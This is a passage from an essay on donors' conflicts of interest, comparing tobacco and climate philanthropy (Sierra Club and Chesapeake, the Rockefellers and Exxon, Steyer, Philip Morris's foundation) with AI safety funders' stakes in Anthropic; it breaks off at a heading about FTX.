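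The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation does not appear to have answered the smokers' groups directly, but it did take steps that bear on the charge. In January 2004 its trustees adopted a *Conflict of Interest Policy* for themselves, their advisers and the staff. In 2009 it hired the Center for Public Program Evaluation to assess its tobacco work independently. Neither step dealt with the shares. Rules for individuals can't remove a conflict that comes from the endowment, and the assessors were judging the programme's results.

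The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation now tries to avoid investing in companies that mainly make or sell tobacco, according to its *Our Financials*. That rule still lets it hold a stake in the rival product. By its own account, in the early 1970s the foundation tried to distance itself from Johnson & Johnson in public while remaining deeply connected in private. That was about twenty years before the tobacco campaign, but it makes the critics' suspicion easier to understand.

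None of this seems to have harmed the foundation or its grantees much. More than 30 states had raised cigarette taxes by the end of the state coalition programme, and in April 2013 the foundation and the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids (2013) announced a new three-year collaboration, backed by another $8 million. The foundation probably avoided harm partly because the case against smoking did not come from it. Bridgespan, a consultancy for non-profit organisations, found that research on secondhand smoke in the 1970s led to the growth of nonsmokers' rights groups, funded largely by concerned citizens. More than 500 towns and cities had passed laws to protect nonsmokers by 1992, before the foundation's grants for coalitions began in 1994.

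### Drug-company money and the advice on quitting

The makers of quitting aids had a more direct influence on the narrower question of how smokers should quit. Federal guidelines issued by the Public Health Service in 2000 advised nearly all smokers who wanted to quit to use patches, gum or other medicines. According to *Nicotine Fix* (Helliker, 2007), a front-page article in the Wall Street Journal of 8 February, the chairman of the 18-member panel that wrote the guidelines, Michael Fiore of the University of Wisconsin, and at least eight other members had ties to companies that made such products.

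GlaxoSmithKline funded Fiore's professorship. His research centre received nearly $1 million from makers of quitting aids in 2004 and $400,000 in 2005, and he personally earned between $10,000 and $40,000 a year from the industry from 1999 to 2004. As the government's expert witness in its 2005 case against the tobacco companies, he proposed how to spend the damages. His plan would have put most of $5.2 billion a year into counselling and medicine. Helliker reported that this could have doubled the market for quitting medicines.

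Fiore denied that he had a conflict of interest and said that hundreds of studies supported his opinion. Under the Institute of Medicine's definition, he had one regardless of what the studies showed. The studies also didn't all agree. Randomised trials had consistently found that medicine helped people to quit, but they compared people who wanted medicine and got it with people who wanted it and got a placebo, and the volunteers tended to be highly motivated. An unpublished National Cancer Institute survey of 8,200 people who had tried to quit found that users of patches or the drug bupropion were more likely to be abstinent after three months, but after nine months people who had used no medicine were doing better. Surveys depend on people's memories, though, and the smokers who choose medicine may be more addicted to begin with.

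The question was open, and half of the panel had links to companies that would profit from one answer. David Blumenthal, who had published widely on conflicts of interest, told Helliker that the chairman should be "unquestionably impartial". Fiore replied that the process was collaborative enough to prevent bias and that only seven of the 26 members revising the guidelines had industry ties.

One critic from within the movement was Michael Siegel, a professor at Boston University who had worked in tobacco control for 21 years. He had reported the panel's financial ties two weeks before the Journal did, according to his post on the blog Tobacco Analysis, *Wall Street Journal Article Highlights Financial Conflicts of Interest of Chair* (2007). Many of his colleagues saw no problem. Fiore and other members of the main society for nicotine research refused all money from tobacco companies, even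 unrestricted grants, but accepted it from drug companies. Harry Lando, a nicotine researcher at the University of Minnesota, told Helliker, "I view the pharmaceutical industry as our ally." The drug companies wanted people to stop smoking, so their money was unlikely to distort advice on whether to quit, but it could easily distort advice on how to quit, since quitting without medicine was the main competitor to their products.

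Helliker reported no drug-company gifts to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, so this evidence does not support criticism that treats all the anti-smoking groups alike. He did report that the American Cancer Society, which had helped to launch the Campaign, let companies put its logo on stop-smoking products in exchange for money. A spokesman defended the arrangement, saying that the companies brought marketing strength to the society's annual quit-smoking day.

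The consequences were modest. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention removed its website's link to GlaxoSmithKline's site about quitting smoking after Helliker asked about it. The revised guidelines, published in May 2008, disclosed some of the panel members' financial ties, although WhyQuit complained that the agency in charge had let people with "significant financial interests" stay on the panel.

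### Chesapeake Energy and the Sierra Club

Brune dated the Sierra Club's Beyond Coal campaign to 2002. A few years later the club's board decided that natural gas, though far from ideal, might be necessary while the country moved from coal to clean energy. In 2007 the club began accepting money from people and subsidiaries tied to Chesapeake Energy, one of the largest gas producers in the United States. By 2010 it had received more than $26 million. Walsh (2012), who broke the story for Time magazine in *How Sierra Club Took Millions From Gas Industry*, reported a total of over $25 million, mostly from Chesapeake's chief executive, Aubrey McClendon, to help fund Beyond Coal.

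McClendon later said openly that he had no regrets, that his industry was in "a market share struggle with coal", and that the demand from about 150 cancelled coal plants would go to gas. The opinion column Washington Merry-Go-Round (2012) quoted his company's spokesman as citing a shared interest in "the expanded use of natural gas, especially in the power sector".

A company's chief executive covertly subsidised a group that agreed with him about coal, which comes closer to Lyon and Maxwell's definition of astroturf than anything in the Senate report on the "Billionaire's Club". The group was not a front, because it had started its campaign five years before the money came and its members sincerely opposed coal. But officials and members who saw the campaign grow could not know that a competitor of the coal industry was paying for part of it.

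In October 2009 the Sierra Club's Atlantic Chapter, which covers New York, called for a ban on fracking, the injection of water and chemicals into rock to release gas. Burger (2012), who co-chaired the chapter's task force on drilling, wrote in *Fracking* that national staff told the chapter its resolution was "not consistent with existing Club policy" and asked it not to speak publicly about the ban. The chapter sent a delegation to San Francisco that November and found that most members of the national board knew little about fracking. The few who did repeated that the country needed gas as a "bridge fuel". Burger took the club's reluctance as a sign that something was wrong.

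Michael Brune became executive director in March 2010. He met delegates from New York and Pennsylvania within two days, Burger wrote, and soon afterwards the club stopped calling gas a clean fuel and deleted the word "bridge" from its energy policy. In mid-August Brune persuaded the board to stop accepting any money from the gas industry and from other fossil fuel companies and their executives. The club turned down another $30 million, more than it had received. Chesapeake's spokesman said the decision to stop was mutual, according to Politico's *Sierra Club took $26M from natural gas* (2012).

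The club then told the public nothing for nearly eighteen months. In late January 2012 an insider tipped off the newsletter Corporate Crime Reporter, which asked the club whether it was taking money from Chesapeake. Two activists in West Virginia emailed Brune the same question. He answered, "We do not and will not take any money from Chesapeake", and said the same of other gas companies. His answer covered only the present and future, so the newsletter asked about the past. The club did not reply for two days. On the evening of Thursday 2 February its spokeswoman offered an interview with Brune and pointed to the story that Time had just published. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Sierra Club Tells Members We Don't Take Money from Chesapeake Energy* (2012) gives this account and accuses the club of trying to mislead its members.

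Brune published his explanation in the Sierra Club's *Clean Energy*. He wrote that he had learned of the gifts after taking the job, while scientists and local chapters were warning him about gas drilling. He said that the board had based its earlier view of gas on the best science of the time, and that the club changed its policy when that view changed. His rule for the future was "We cannot accept money from an industry we need to change." He did not explain why the club had not disclosed the gifts or the break.

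The order of events partly supports him. The club was changing its position on gas months before the money stopped, and it gave up $30 million to finish the change, which is hard to explain if it had sold its opinion. But a new director had also arrived, and nobody can say whether the old leadership would have listened to the New York chapter sooner without Chesapeake's money. By Brune's own account, the board accepted gas in the same period as the first gifts. Even if no donor asked for anything, staff who knew where the money came from had a reason not to welcome the chapter's complaints.

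The disclosure damaged the club's standing with the people it depended on. In *Not so strange bedfellows*, Adams (2012) described "feelings of betrayal" among longtime members. Adams supports nuclear power, which competes with gas. Burger said that many who had suspected the truth were relieved, but that the national leadership still had "a long way to go to restore trust". Some of the anger was about policy and predated the disclosure. Lisa Wright, an officer of a chapter in upstate New York, resigned in May 2011 because the club wanted to regulate fracking and she wanted to prohibit it (CounterPunch, 2012).

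The Sierra Club's board took a real risk when it refused $30 million from Chesapeake, because Bloomberg's first gift came eleven months later, in July 2011. Washington Merry-Go-Round suggested that his gift made the loss easy to bear. Bloomberg also had investments in gas, but his funding was public.

### Gore's "every penny"

On 24 April 2009 Al Gore testified before a House subcommittee on a bill that would have limited greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit them, a system called cap and trade. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from his home state of Tennessee, asked him about Kleiner Perkins, a venture capital firm that she said had invested about $1 billion in 40 companies that would benefit from the bill. Gore laughed and said he was a partner there, according to The Hill's *Blackburn challenges Gore's motives*. She asked whether he would benefit personally.

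In the transcript that Grist (2009) published, Gore said that he had invested in the green economy but had put "every penny that I have made" into the Alliance for Climate Protection, a non-profit. When Blackburn asked if he would give up any profit, he repeated that everything from his film, his book and his renewable energy investments had gone to the Alliance. He added that anyone who thought greed had driven his thirty years of work on the climate did not know him.

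Gore admitted the stake and said he did not keep the proceeds, which is a weaker reply than the no-gain defence that Steyer tried to use against the Kochs. It answers the suspicion that Gore wanted the bill so he could live more richly, but only if the listener believes him, since he produced no records. Dustin Moskovitz has since made a similar reply about his AI investments.

Gore spoke about money he had already made, but the bill would have affected future profits, and a partner's share in a venture fund can rise in value years before it pays out. He also chaired the Alliance, as NBC Washington's *Is Gore Greedy?* pointed out, and its purpose was to campaign on climate change. If the bill had made his investments more valuable, he would have had more money for campaigning.

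The Capital Research Center, a conservative group that monitors charities, mocked Gore the same day in *Al Gore has a conflict of interest?* (2009). A hostile blog post, *Al Gore Lies to Reps About His Global Warming Money Machine* (2009), cited a Bloomberg report that his net worth had risen from $2 million to more than $100 million in seven years. Gore had other sources of wealth and never claimed to give away all his income, so the increase doesn't show he lied, but it does show why a donor who replies "I gave it all away" needs accounts that someone else can check. The Nation's sympathetic *The Nefarious Al Gore* treated the exchange as a failed ambush.

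The House passed the bill two months later, but the Senate never voted on it. Gore did not have to change his position or apologise, and the exchange did little visible damage to the organisations he worked with.

### Why the Sierra Club suffered most

Any explanation of the difference is an inference from a handful of cases that differed in several ways at once. Secrecy seems to me the most plausible

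## Donors whose money came from the industry itself

Donors with a stake in a rival product gained, if at all, when a competing industry shrank, but an AI safety donor who owns AI shares has some wealth that depends on the industry the campaign wants to restrain. The tobacco and climate campaigns had a few donors like this. Heirs to the Standard Oil fortune paid for reporting that embarrassed ExxonMobil. Tom Steyer became a leading climate donor after running a hedge fund that had financed coal mines. Philip Morris International pledged about $1 billion to a foundation for ending smoking while still selling cigarettes.

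### The Rockefellers and ExxonMobil

John D. Rockefeller founded Standard Oil in 1870, and ExxonMobil is the largest company to come out of its break-up. His descendants lead several charities, including the Rockefeller Family Fund and the larger Rockefeller Brothers Fund. In 2015 the Family Fund gave $200,000 to Columbia University's journalism school, and the Brothers Fund gave the same amount to Inside Climate News, according to Joselow (2021), *Why Exxon hates the Rockefellers, its founding family*.

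That autumn both teams of reporters published evidence that Exxon's own scientists had largely understood climate change by the early 1980s. In 1982 the director of an Exxon laboratory wrote that a clear scientific consensus had emerged. In 1988 a public affairs manager drafted a memo stating that the company's position was to emphasise the uncertainty. After the reports were published, New York's attorney general began investigating whether the company had misled the public and its shareholders.

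On 23 March 2016 the Rockefeller Family Fund announced that it would sell its fossil fuel investments and called ExxonMobil's conduct "morally reprehensible". Reuters' *End of an Era as Rockefeller’s Heirs Divest From “Morally Reprehensible” Exxon* (2016) quoted a company spokesman, who said the sale was no surprise because the fund had paid for misleading stories. The company told other reporters that the fund was "already funding a conspiracy against us".

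The company and its allies relied heavily on a meeting of campaigners that the fund had hosted in Manhattan that January. An email about the meeting listed possible goals, including persuading the public that Exxon was a corrupt institution. AFP (2016) called the meeting secret and reported that goal as its purpose. In May Lamar Smith, the Republican chairman of the House science committee, accused the fund, seven other organisations and 17 attorneys general of a coordinated attack on free speech. When they refused to hand over their correspondence, he subpoenaed all eight organisations and two of the attorneys general.

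David Kaiser, a member of the family, and Lee Wasserman, the fund's director, answered in two articles in The New York Review of Books late in 2016. They admitted most of the facts, including that the fund had paid for the Columbia reporting, hosted the meeting and told state attorneys general that Exxon seemed to have hidden business risks from its investors. They denied that this was a conspiracy, arguing that Americans have long organised this way to deal with social problems and that only a government can violate the First Amendment. In a footnote, they said that someone outside the fund had written the email, which they thought contained "some rhetorical bravado" but was mostly close to the truth.

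Their account conflicted with what Wasserman had told Reuters in March, that the fund's work targeted no specific company. In December, he and Kaiser wrote that the investigation had seemed promising because Exxon in particular had led the denial of climate change. They also said they had not known that Inside Climate News was looking into Exxon, although their fund had given the outlet money.

Kaiser and Wasserman used both the disclosure defence and the evidence defence. The evidence defence was stronger, because the reporters quoted Exxon's own papers, which readers could check without trusting the Rockefellers. Exxon complained that the reporters had cherry-picked the documents, and pointed to the peer-reviewed climate research it had published for decades. Kaiser and Wasserman replied that almost no one in the public would have read that research, whereas Exxon's advertisements ran in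 The New York Times. The publisher of Inside Climate News told Joselow that Exxon had never asked for a correction.

The evidence was less decisive in court. AMAC's *Standard Oil Heiress Wages War on Oil Industry*, a hostile opinion piece, notes that a New York court in 2019 dismissed the claim that Exxon had misled investors about the cost of climate regulation. That claim was about what Exxon told investors, not what its scientists knew.

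### The fund's remaining oil shares

The Rockefellers' oil money was old, but their Family Fund still had fossil fuel investments. *Rockefellers Dump Exxon Holdings That Made Family's Fortune* (Carroll, 2016) puts these at about 6% of the fund's $130 million, or roughly $8 million. In a statement reprinted by Nonprofit Quarterly (2016), the fund said its board had told its advisers to get rid of ExxonMobil shares immediately. The fund therefore seems to have owned some of them while it was paying reporters to investigate the company.

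The fund would lose money if the reporting hurt the share price, so its stake gave it a financial reason not to support the campaign. The loss would have been small, since even the complete collapse of every fossil fuel company would have cost the fund only 6% of its endowment. ExxonMobil's defenders complained about the Rockefellers' influence and ingratitude but rarely mentioned profit. A writer at FTI Consulting, whose clients include Exxon, objected that the family "owes its riches to the very company it is now seeking to destroy", which is hard to reconcile with a claim that the family was doing it for the money.

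Some family members had first tried to use their shares to change the company. For more than ten years they met senior executives and then proposed resolutions at annual meetings, and the company defeated every one. Neva Rockefeller Goodwin, a great-granddaughter of the founder, told Joselow that the talks had achieved only the end of an advertisement about Exxon's commitment to fighting global warming. In 2016 she sold her shares and gave the $400,000 to the Family Fund's environmental programme. Their experience suggests that a donor who keeps a minority stake to influence a company may achieve very little.

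The Rockefeller charities gave more than $3 million between 2015 and 2019 to organisations that supported climate lawsuits against oil companies. By 2024 they had supported more than 30 such lawsuits, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2024). A lawyer at EarthRights International, one of the recipients, told Joselow that letting funders direct a case would seriously breach legal ethics. Exxon's attacks don't seem to have driven allies away, and campaigners kept taking the money.

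### Steyer and Farallon's coal

Steyer founded the hedge fund Farallon Capital Management in 1986 and left it at the end of 2012 to work on climate change. In 2014, when he promised to spend up to $100 million on that year's elections, reporters went through the firm's record.

The most damaging account was *Prominent Environmentalist Helped Fund Coal Projects* (Barbaro and Davenport, 2014), published in The New York Times that July. They found that over 15 years Farallon had put hundreds of millions of dollars into companies that ran coal mines and coal-fired power plants from Indonesia to China. In 2004 it lent at least $60 million to the buyers of Berau, an Indonesian mining company. Berau's output rose from about 9 million tons that year to 20 million in 2012. Together, the mines Barbaro and Davenport examined had increased production by about 70 million tons a year since receiving Farallon's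 money, more coal than Britain used annually. Coal prices and demand were rising at the time, so the mines would probably have grown somewhat anyway, but a banker involved in the Berau deal said Farallon's loans had helped the industry expand.

Steyer had cut his ties in stages, according to The Washington Post's *Tom Steyer’s slow, and ongoing, conversion from fossil-fuels investor to climate activist* (2014), published a month earlier. In late 2012 he sold his stake in Farallon's management and, according to his spokeswoman, told the firm to take coal and tar sands out of his personal investments. He extended the instruction to gas and other oil only in late 2013, and she expected the process to finish by the end of June 2014. She gave the Post no documents to confirm this. Barbaro and Davenport found that he was still a passive investor in Farallon, with a portfolio that excluded fossil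 fuels, and his aides wouldn't tell them how much he had invested there.

Critics gave a less flattering account of the timing. Capital Research Center quoted a Wall Street Journal columnist who wrote that Steyer had campaigned for months with his money still in Farallon, and had promised to move it only after the press noticed, in July 2013. In both accounts, he was publicly attacking fossil fuels while he still had money invested in them. When he told C-SPAN in April 2014 that his causes had nothing to do with his assets, the sale of his oil and gas investments was not complete.

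Most of those investments would have lost value if Steyer's policies had passed, so he had little to gain. The exception was Farallon's investment in Kinder Morgan, which owned a pipeline from the Canadian tar sands to the Pacific and wanted to expand it. Steyer was campaigning against the Keystone XL pipeline, which would have carried tar sands oil to American refineries. Industry analysts told the Post that expanding Kinder Morgan's pipeline would give oil producers an alternative if Keystone failed. So for a time Steyer had a stake in a rival to the project he was fighting. He promised to sell it and give away the profits, and he announced a $2 million fund for victims of extreme weather on the day the Post was asking about his investments. If the profit was about that much, it was tiny compared with his political spending.

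### How opponents used the record

Cory Gardner, a Republican Senate candidate in Colorado whose opponent had benefited from Steyer's money, said the coal investments badly damaged Steyer's credibility. Thom Tillis, who was running in North Carolina, planned to portray Steyer and the Democratic candidate as hypocrites. In *The Epic Hypocrisy of Tom Steyer* (2014), the blog Power Line accused Steyer of having made money from coal and hoping to make more from its decline, arguing that a ban on coal-fired power plants would raise the value of his solar projects. Neither Gardner nor Tillis alleged that he would profit from climate policy.

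Steyer's allies had a good answer to the charge of hypocrisy. Bill McKibben, the founder of 350.org, said that selling fossil fuel investments and then working on the problem was "precisely what we want people to do". Steyer also gave up large tax advantages and a share of future profits by leaving, and a law professor who studied hedge fund pay told the Post that such a complete break was unusual for a founder. Naked Capitalism's *New York Times Hit Piece on Tom Steyer and Fossil Fuel Divestment* (2014) went too far in his defense. It claimed that he had sold his fossil fuel holdings more than a year earlier, but his own spokeswoman said he had only just finished.

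Dale Jamieson, a New York University professor who admired Steyer's campaign, objected that Steyer was spending coal profits to close American power plants while the mines that Farallon had financed in Asia kept producing. If Steyer won, Jamieson argued, ordinary workers would bear costs that a billionaire would barely notice. Selling the shares could not resolve this objection, because the mines were still there and Steyer still had the money.

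Steyer's opponents were still using his record against him twelve years later, when he ran for governor of California in 2026. The former congresswoman Katie Porter told him in a debate that he had made his billions "off fossil fuels". He replied that business groups were spending money to stop him and said, "That's how you know I'm for real," according to Associated Press' *Billionaire Tom Steyer wants to take on the rich* (2026). PG&E, the state's biggest energy utility, had put at least $13.5 million into opposing him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *PG&E goes after gubernatorial candidate Tom Steyer. He welcomes the fight* (2026). The advertisements it helped to pay for left out his energy policies and attacked Farallon's investments in coal and private detention centres.

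Steyer's reply is a version of the industry-spending defence that a donor with an embarrassing past can still use. Companies that pay to defeat a candidate presumably expect to lose money if that candidate wins. This defence can't show that every critic works for a company, and Porter was a rival Democrat who had also criticised how Steyer used his fortune. Steyer was out of the race after the June primary, and Bolt (2026) celebrated his defeat from the right in *California Is Now Safe From the Policies of Tom Steyer*. Nobody can say how much his coal record mattered, since many voters also disliked a billionaire spending more than $150 million of his own money on a campaign.

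### A foundation that a cigarette company paid for

The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World began in September 2017, when Philip Morris International announced that it would give the foundation about $1 billion over 12 years. Derek Yach, the foundation's president, described it as an independent body that would fund research on ending smoking. He said its governing documents guaranteed an independent research agenda and strict protection from conflicts of interest.

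Van der Eijk, Bero and Malone (2019) tested that claim in *Philip Morris International-funded 'Foundation for a Smoke-Free World'*, published in *Tobacco Control*. They read the certificate of incorporation, the bylaws and the pledge agreement, and found many loopholes, especially in the rules on conflicts of interest. They also listed what the foundation had not published by July 2018, including signed contracts, salaries, a conflict of interest policy that nobody could waive, and the company's internal business case for spending the money. But they thought even full disclosure would not be enough, because the foundation's purpose and leader both came out of a private negotiation between Yach and the company, which had paid for the arrangement. Their analysis can show what the documents allowed, but not whether the company interfered with any particular grant.

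Philip Morris's money also came with a purpose that suited its business. *Philip Morris Smoke Free Foundation* (2018), on the Tobacco Control blog, includes the lawyer Jonathan Liberman's reading of the pledge agreement. He noted that the foundation was to end smoking only through alternative products that reduce harm. Philip Morris has a commercial interest in such products, but none in people never starting to smoke or quitting without buying a substitute. Liberman concluded that the foundation's staff might be free to run it from day to day, but only within limits the company set.

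Yach defended the foundation in The Lancet by citing a 2009 paper that gave eight criteria for judging research programmes, including programmes that take tobacco money. He said the foundation met all eight. Joanna Cohen and Thomas Eissenberg, who co-wrote the paper, publicly disagreed, citing the foundation's lack of independence and the good publicity it gave the company. In 2017 the World Health Organization advised governments not to work with the foundation. Early in 2018, seventeen universities in Canada and the United States announced that they would not take its money. They argued that a company that truly wanted a smoke-free world would stop making and advertising cigarettes and stop suing to block tobacco control.

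In September 2023 the foundation announced that the pledge had ended early. Philip Morris paid a final $122.5 million, after paying $17.5 million that July, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Foundation for a Smoke-Free World*. The new chief executive, Clifford Douglas, claimed that there was no longer any reason to doubt the foundation's independence, but Corporate Accountability's *Once a front group, always a front group* (2023) rejected this. In May 2024 the foundation changed its name to Global Action to End Smoking. Vaping Post's *The Foundation for a Smoke Free World Unveils New Name* (2024) reports that Douglas often said he had made the company "throw the money over the wall, turn around, and walk away".

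Douglas had a point about the money, because a company that has paid in full can't threaten to stop paying. Most of the remaining money went into American corporate bonds and government debt, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Foundation for a Smoke-Free World Grantees*, so the foundation's income no longer depended on Philip Morris's performance. By that measure, the foundation was more independent of Philip Morris than the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation had been of Johnson & Johnson during the early anti-smoking grants.

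This didn't satisfy the critics. The World Health Organization's *Alert on Philip Morris-funded Foundation name change* (2024) repeated its refusal to work with the group, saying it was still spending the company's money and that its activities supported the industry's wider strategy. In June 2025 Expose Tobacco's *Global Action to End Smoking Tax Return Suggests Business as Usual* (2025) reported that the chief executive had left suddenly and argued that little else had changed. Expose Tobacco campaigns against the industry, so its reading of the accounts is not neutral. But the complaint about the foundation's origins doesn't depend on those accounts, and no later change to its investments could remove it.

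### What separated the accepted donors from the rejected one

The three donors differed in how completely their ties to the industry had ended, whether their position cost the company anything, and who controlled the grants.

| Donor | Tie to the industry | Effect on the company | Who controlled the grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rockefeller Family Fund | About 6% of its endowment in fossil fuels until it began to sell in 2016 | Harmful: it paid for reporting that led to investigations | The fund's board |
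| Tom Steyer | Sold in stages from 2012 to 2014 | Little effect on Farallon's foreign coal mines, though he gave up his own share of profits | Steyer |
| Foundation for a Smoke-Free World | Philip Morris was the sole funder until 2023 | Possibly helpful: its research favoured products that the company sells | Foundation staff, within a purpose agreed with the company |

A clean break from the industry can't explain the reactions on its own. The Family Fund still owned oil shares when it paid for the Exxon reporting, and climate campaigners welcomed its money. The smoke-free foundation cut its financial tie in 2023, and health authorities still refused to deal with it. Its opponents were mostly people who shared its stated aim of ending smoking, whereas the attacks on the Rockefellers and Steyer came largely from oil companies, utilities and rival politicians. Campaigners seem to have cared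 most about whether the money served the industry's interests. (They also had reasons of their own to be lenient, since many of them wanted grants from the Rockefellers and Steyer.)

### What AI safety donors share with them

Unlike Philip Morris, most AI safety donors are individuals who own shares, and the companies they own shares in did not create their foundations. Jaan Tallinn can choose his grantees without asking an AI company, and no company whose shares he owns can set his fund's purpose. Elon Musk is closer to the Philip Morris case because he controls an AI company and also gives to AI safety. A gift to a safety group from an AI company itself would be closer still, particularly if the company picked the group's leader or limited its work to safety measures that the company sells.

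A cigarette company such as Philip Morris can gain from a campaign against smoking if it also sells the replacement. Similarly, an AI company that presents itself as the careful one could gain from a campaign against its competitors, and so could a donor who owns shares in it.

Like the Rockefellers, AI safety donors openly pay for criticism of an industry in which they have money. But the Family Fund's oil stake was small and the fortune behind it was a century old, while AI donors' stakes are recent and some are large. The Rockefellers and Steyer also got rich from an industry before turning against it, whereas Moskovitz and Tallinn were already rich when they put money into AI companies, some of it after they had begun to worry about the dangers. Not having known at the time is therefore a weaker excuse for them than it was for Steyer. They would have to argue that investing was compatible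 with their worry, or even helped to address it.

Opponents will probably search AI safety donors' portfolios, as they did Steyer's, and his case suggests that vague answers about dates and amounts make the scrutiny worse. Steyer could at least say that he had sold his stake and given up future profits. A donor who still owns AI shares can't say that, and selling them now would not remove Jamieson's objection, because the companies would keep whatever they had built with the money.

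None of these donors kept a large stake in an industry while paying for a campaign to restrain it. The Family Fund came closest, with about $8 million at risk in the few months between the Exxon stories and its decision to sell.

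## What AI safety donors own in AI companies

Dustin Moskovitz, Cari Tuna and Jaan Tallinn have all funded AI safety work after investing in a single AI company. Those investments are now worth billions, far more than the Rockefeller Family Fund had in fossil fuels. None of the three donors has published the size of the holding, so the public figures are journalists' estimates, which vary widely.

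The company is Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot. Seven former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded it in 2021. On 28 May that year Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million in its first large funding round, led by Tallinn. Moskovitz also took part, as did former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, an investor named James McClave and a non-profit called the Center for Emerging Risk Research. Anthropic did not say how much each investor put in. Later accounts sometimes merge this round with the next one and so disagree about who led it, but the announcement names Tallinn as the lead investor.

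### Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna

Moskovitz and Tuna started giving seriously in 2010, when she left journalism and set out to give away most of their wealth, according to Associated Press' *Billionaire Cari Tuna on why the organization she started will offer free* (2025). Open Philanthropy's staff page *Dustin Moskovitz*, which predates its renaming as Coefficient Giving, lists the couple as its main funders. In September, Smith's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026) reported that their fortune had supplied most of the $7 billion given so far, and that Coefficient Giving expected to give $2 billion this year. An Associated Press story carried by the Utah broadcaster KSL in November put the total since 2014 above $8 billion. Both totals cover every cause, including global health and animal welfare.

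In early 2025 the couple moved their Anthropic shares into a non-profit organisation that they have not named. Forbes reported the transfer and by November 2025 had estimated that the shares were worth $500 million, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. Forbes later said the holding was at most 0.8% of Anthropic.

These estimates are consistent only if the $500 million was the value at about the time of the transfer. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $183 billion that September, according to the Estonian business newspaper Äripäev's *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025). At the March valuation, $500 million is about 0.8% of the company, which matches Forbes' upper limit. At the September valuation, it is less than 0.3%. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at about $1.5 trillion,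 so the holding would now be worth about $12 billion in the first case and $4 billion in the second. Both figures are probably somewhat high, because Anthropic has issued new shares since those valuations, which reduces existing shareholders' fraction of the company.

The legal owner of the shares is also unclear. Moskovitz wrote, "Our Anthropic shares are entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit." Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, wrote that the shares did not literally go to his organisation. The couple's foundation, Good Ventures, reported $10.1 billion in assets in its latest available tax filing. The filing listed hundreds of public stocks by name but grouped private investments into general categories, so Protos could not find Anthropic there. Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025) described the recipient only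 as a non-profit vehicle that would reinvest the returns.

If the transfer happened as described, it removed most of the couple's private gain, but a conflict of interest remains, as it does whenever a foundation holds the shares. Outsiders can't check the arrangement without knowing which organisation received the shares. The amounts are also much larger than in Bloomberg's case. His share of White Star Petroleum was worth less than half of what he gave to the campaign against coal. On the higher estimate, the couple's Anthropic shares are worth more than Coefficient Giving has given to all causes since 2014.

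The couple may also have a stake in Meta, Facebook's parent company, which builds its own AI models. It is unclear how many shares they still own.

### Jaan Tallinn

Tallinn was worried about AI well before he invested in Anthropic. He co-founded the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute, and in 2020 he told CNBC that humanity had a one-in-six chance of not surviving the century, according to Mint's *Who is Jaan Tallinn?*. He had owned Anthropic shares for nearly two years when the Future of Life Institute published its 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments.

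Tallinn was also an early investor in DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, and held his stake until Google bought the company in 2014. Google did not publish what each investor received.

He has summed up his policy as investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He argues that well-known AI founders can easily raise money from others, that he can give more when he is richer, and that AI safety needs his money most if AI progresses quickly. The last two points resemble Roth Tran's idea of mission hedging, although he didn't present them that way. He also accepts that the criticism of his investments is fair when he considers investing in AI as a policy that many people like him might follow.

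Tallinn made the Anthropic investment through his company Metaplanet. According to Äripäev, the first round valued Anthropic at $623 million, so that round's investors together bought between a sixth and a fifth of the company, depending on whether the valuation included the new money. Tallinn's share of this is not public. He told the newspaper that several later rounds had heavily diluted Metaplanet's holding. He also invested in the second round, in 2022.

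Äripäev's *Anthropicu IPO kasvatas Jaan Tallinna vara üle 15 miljardi* (2026), published on the day of the listing, reports that estimates of what Jaan Tallinn now owns differ by billions of euros. The newspaper put his total wealth at €15.5 billion, up from €474 million in its 2024 ranking of the richest Estonians. If all €15.5 billion were Anthropic stock, he would own a little over 1% of the company. Mint wrote that his proceeds could reach tens of billions of dollars, depending on dilution and whether he had sold any shares. That figure is hard to reconcile with Äripäev's estimate.

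Tallinn has not announced a transfer like the one Moskovitz and Tuna made. As far as is publicly known, he still owns his shares through his own company, so he would personally gain if they rose in value. He gives partly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose listed grants rose from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024. He has said that about half of his philanthropy does not appear on that list, and that he could give more if his investments were easier to sell.

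### Holden Karnofsky and OpenAI

Open Philanthropy had ties to AI companies before Moskovitz bought any Anthropic shares. In 2017 it gave $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit, and Holden Karnofsky, who had co-founded Open Philanthropy with Moskovitz and Tuna, joined OpenAI's board. The grant gave Open Philanthropy influence at OpenAI but no shares, so neither the couple nor Karnofsky acquired a stake through it.

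Karnofsky was also close to the people who would found Anthropic. He had been a roommate of Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, and while Karnofsky was engaged to Dario's sister Daniela, the couple lived with Dario. The Amodeis left OpenAI in late 2020 and started Anthropic, where Dario is chief executive and Daniela is president. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021. He joined Anthropic in January 2025, according to *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025). He works on the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of its models.

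Karnofsky's stake in Anthropic is mostly his wife's. The company's prospectus lists her as owning 241 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the November listing price. Karnofsky's own holdings as an employee are not public. He no longer runs Open Philanthropy's successor, so he does not decide its grants, but he helped build much of the field it funds while he was there.

Berger told Smith, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," and said that Coefficient Giving did not have the same personal stakes in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI as others. That is probably true of Berger, who has no publicly known holding in Anthropic, but it is less obviously true of the organisation's main funders.

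### The shares that FTX bought

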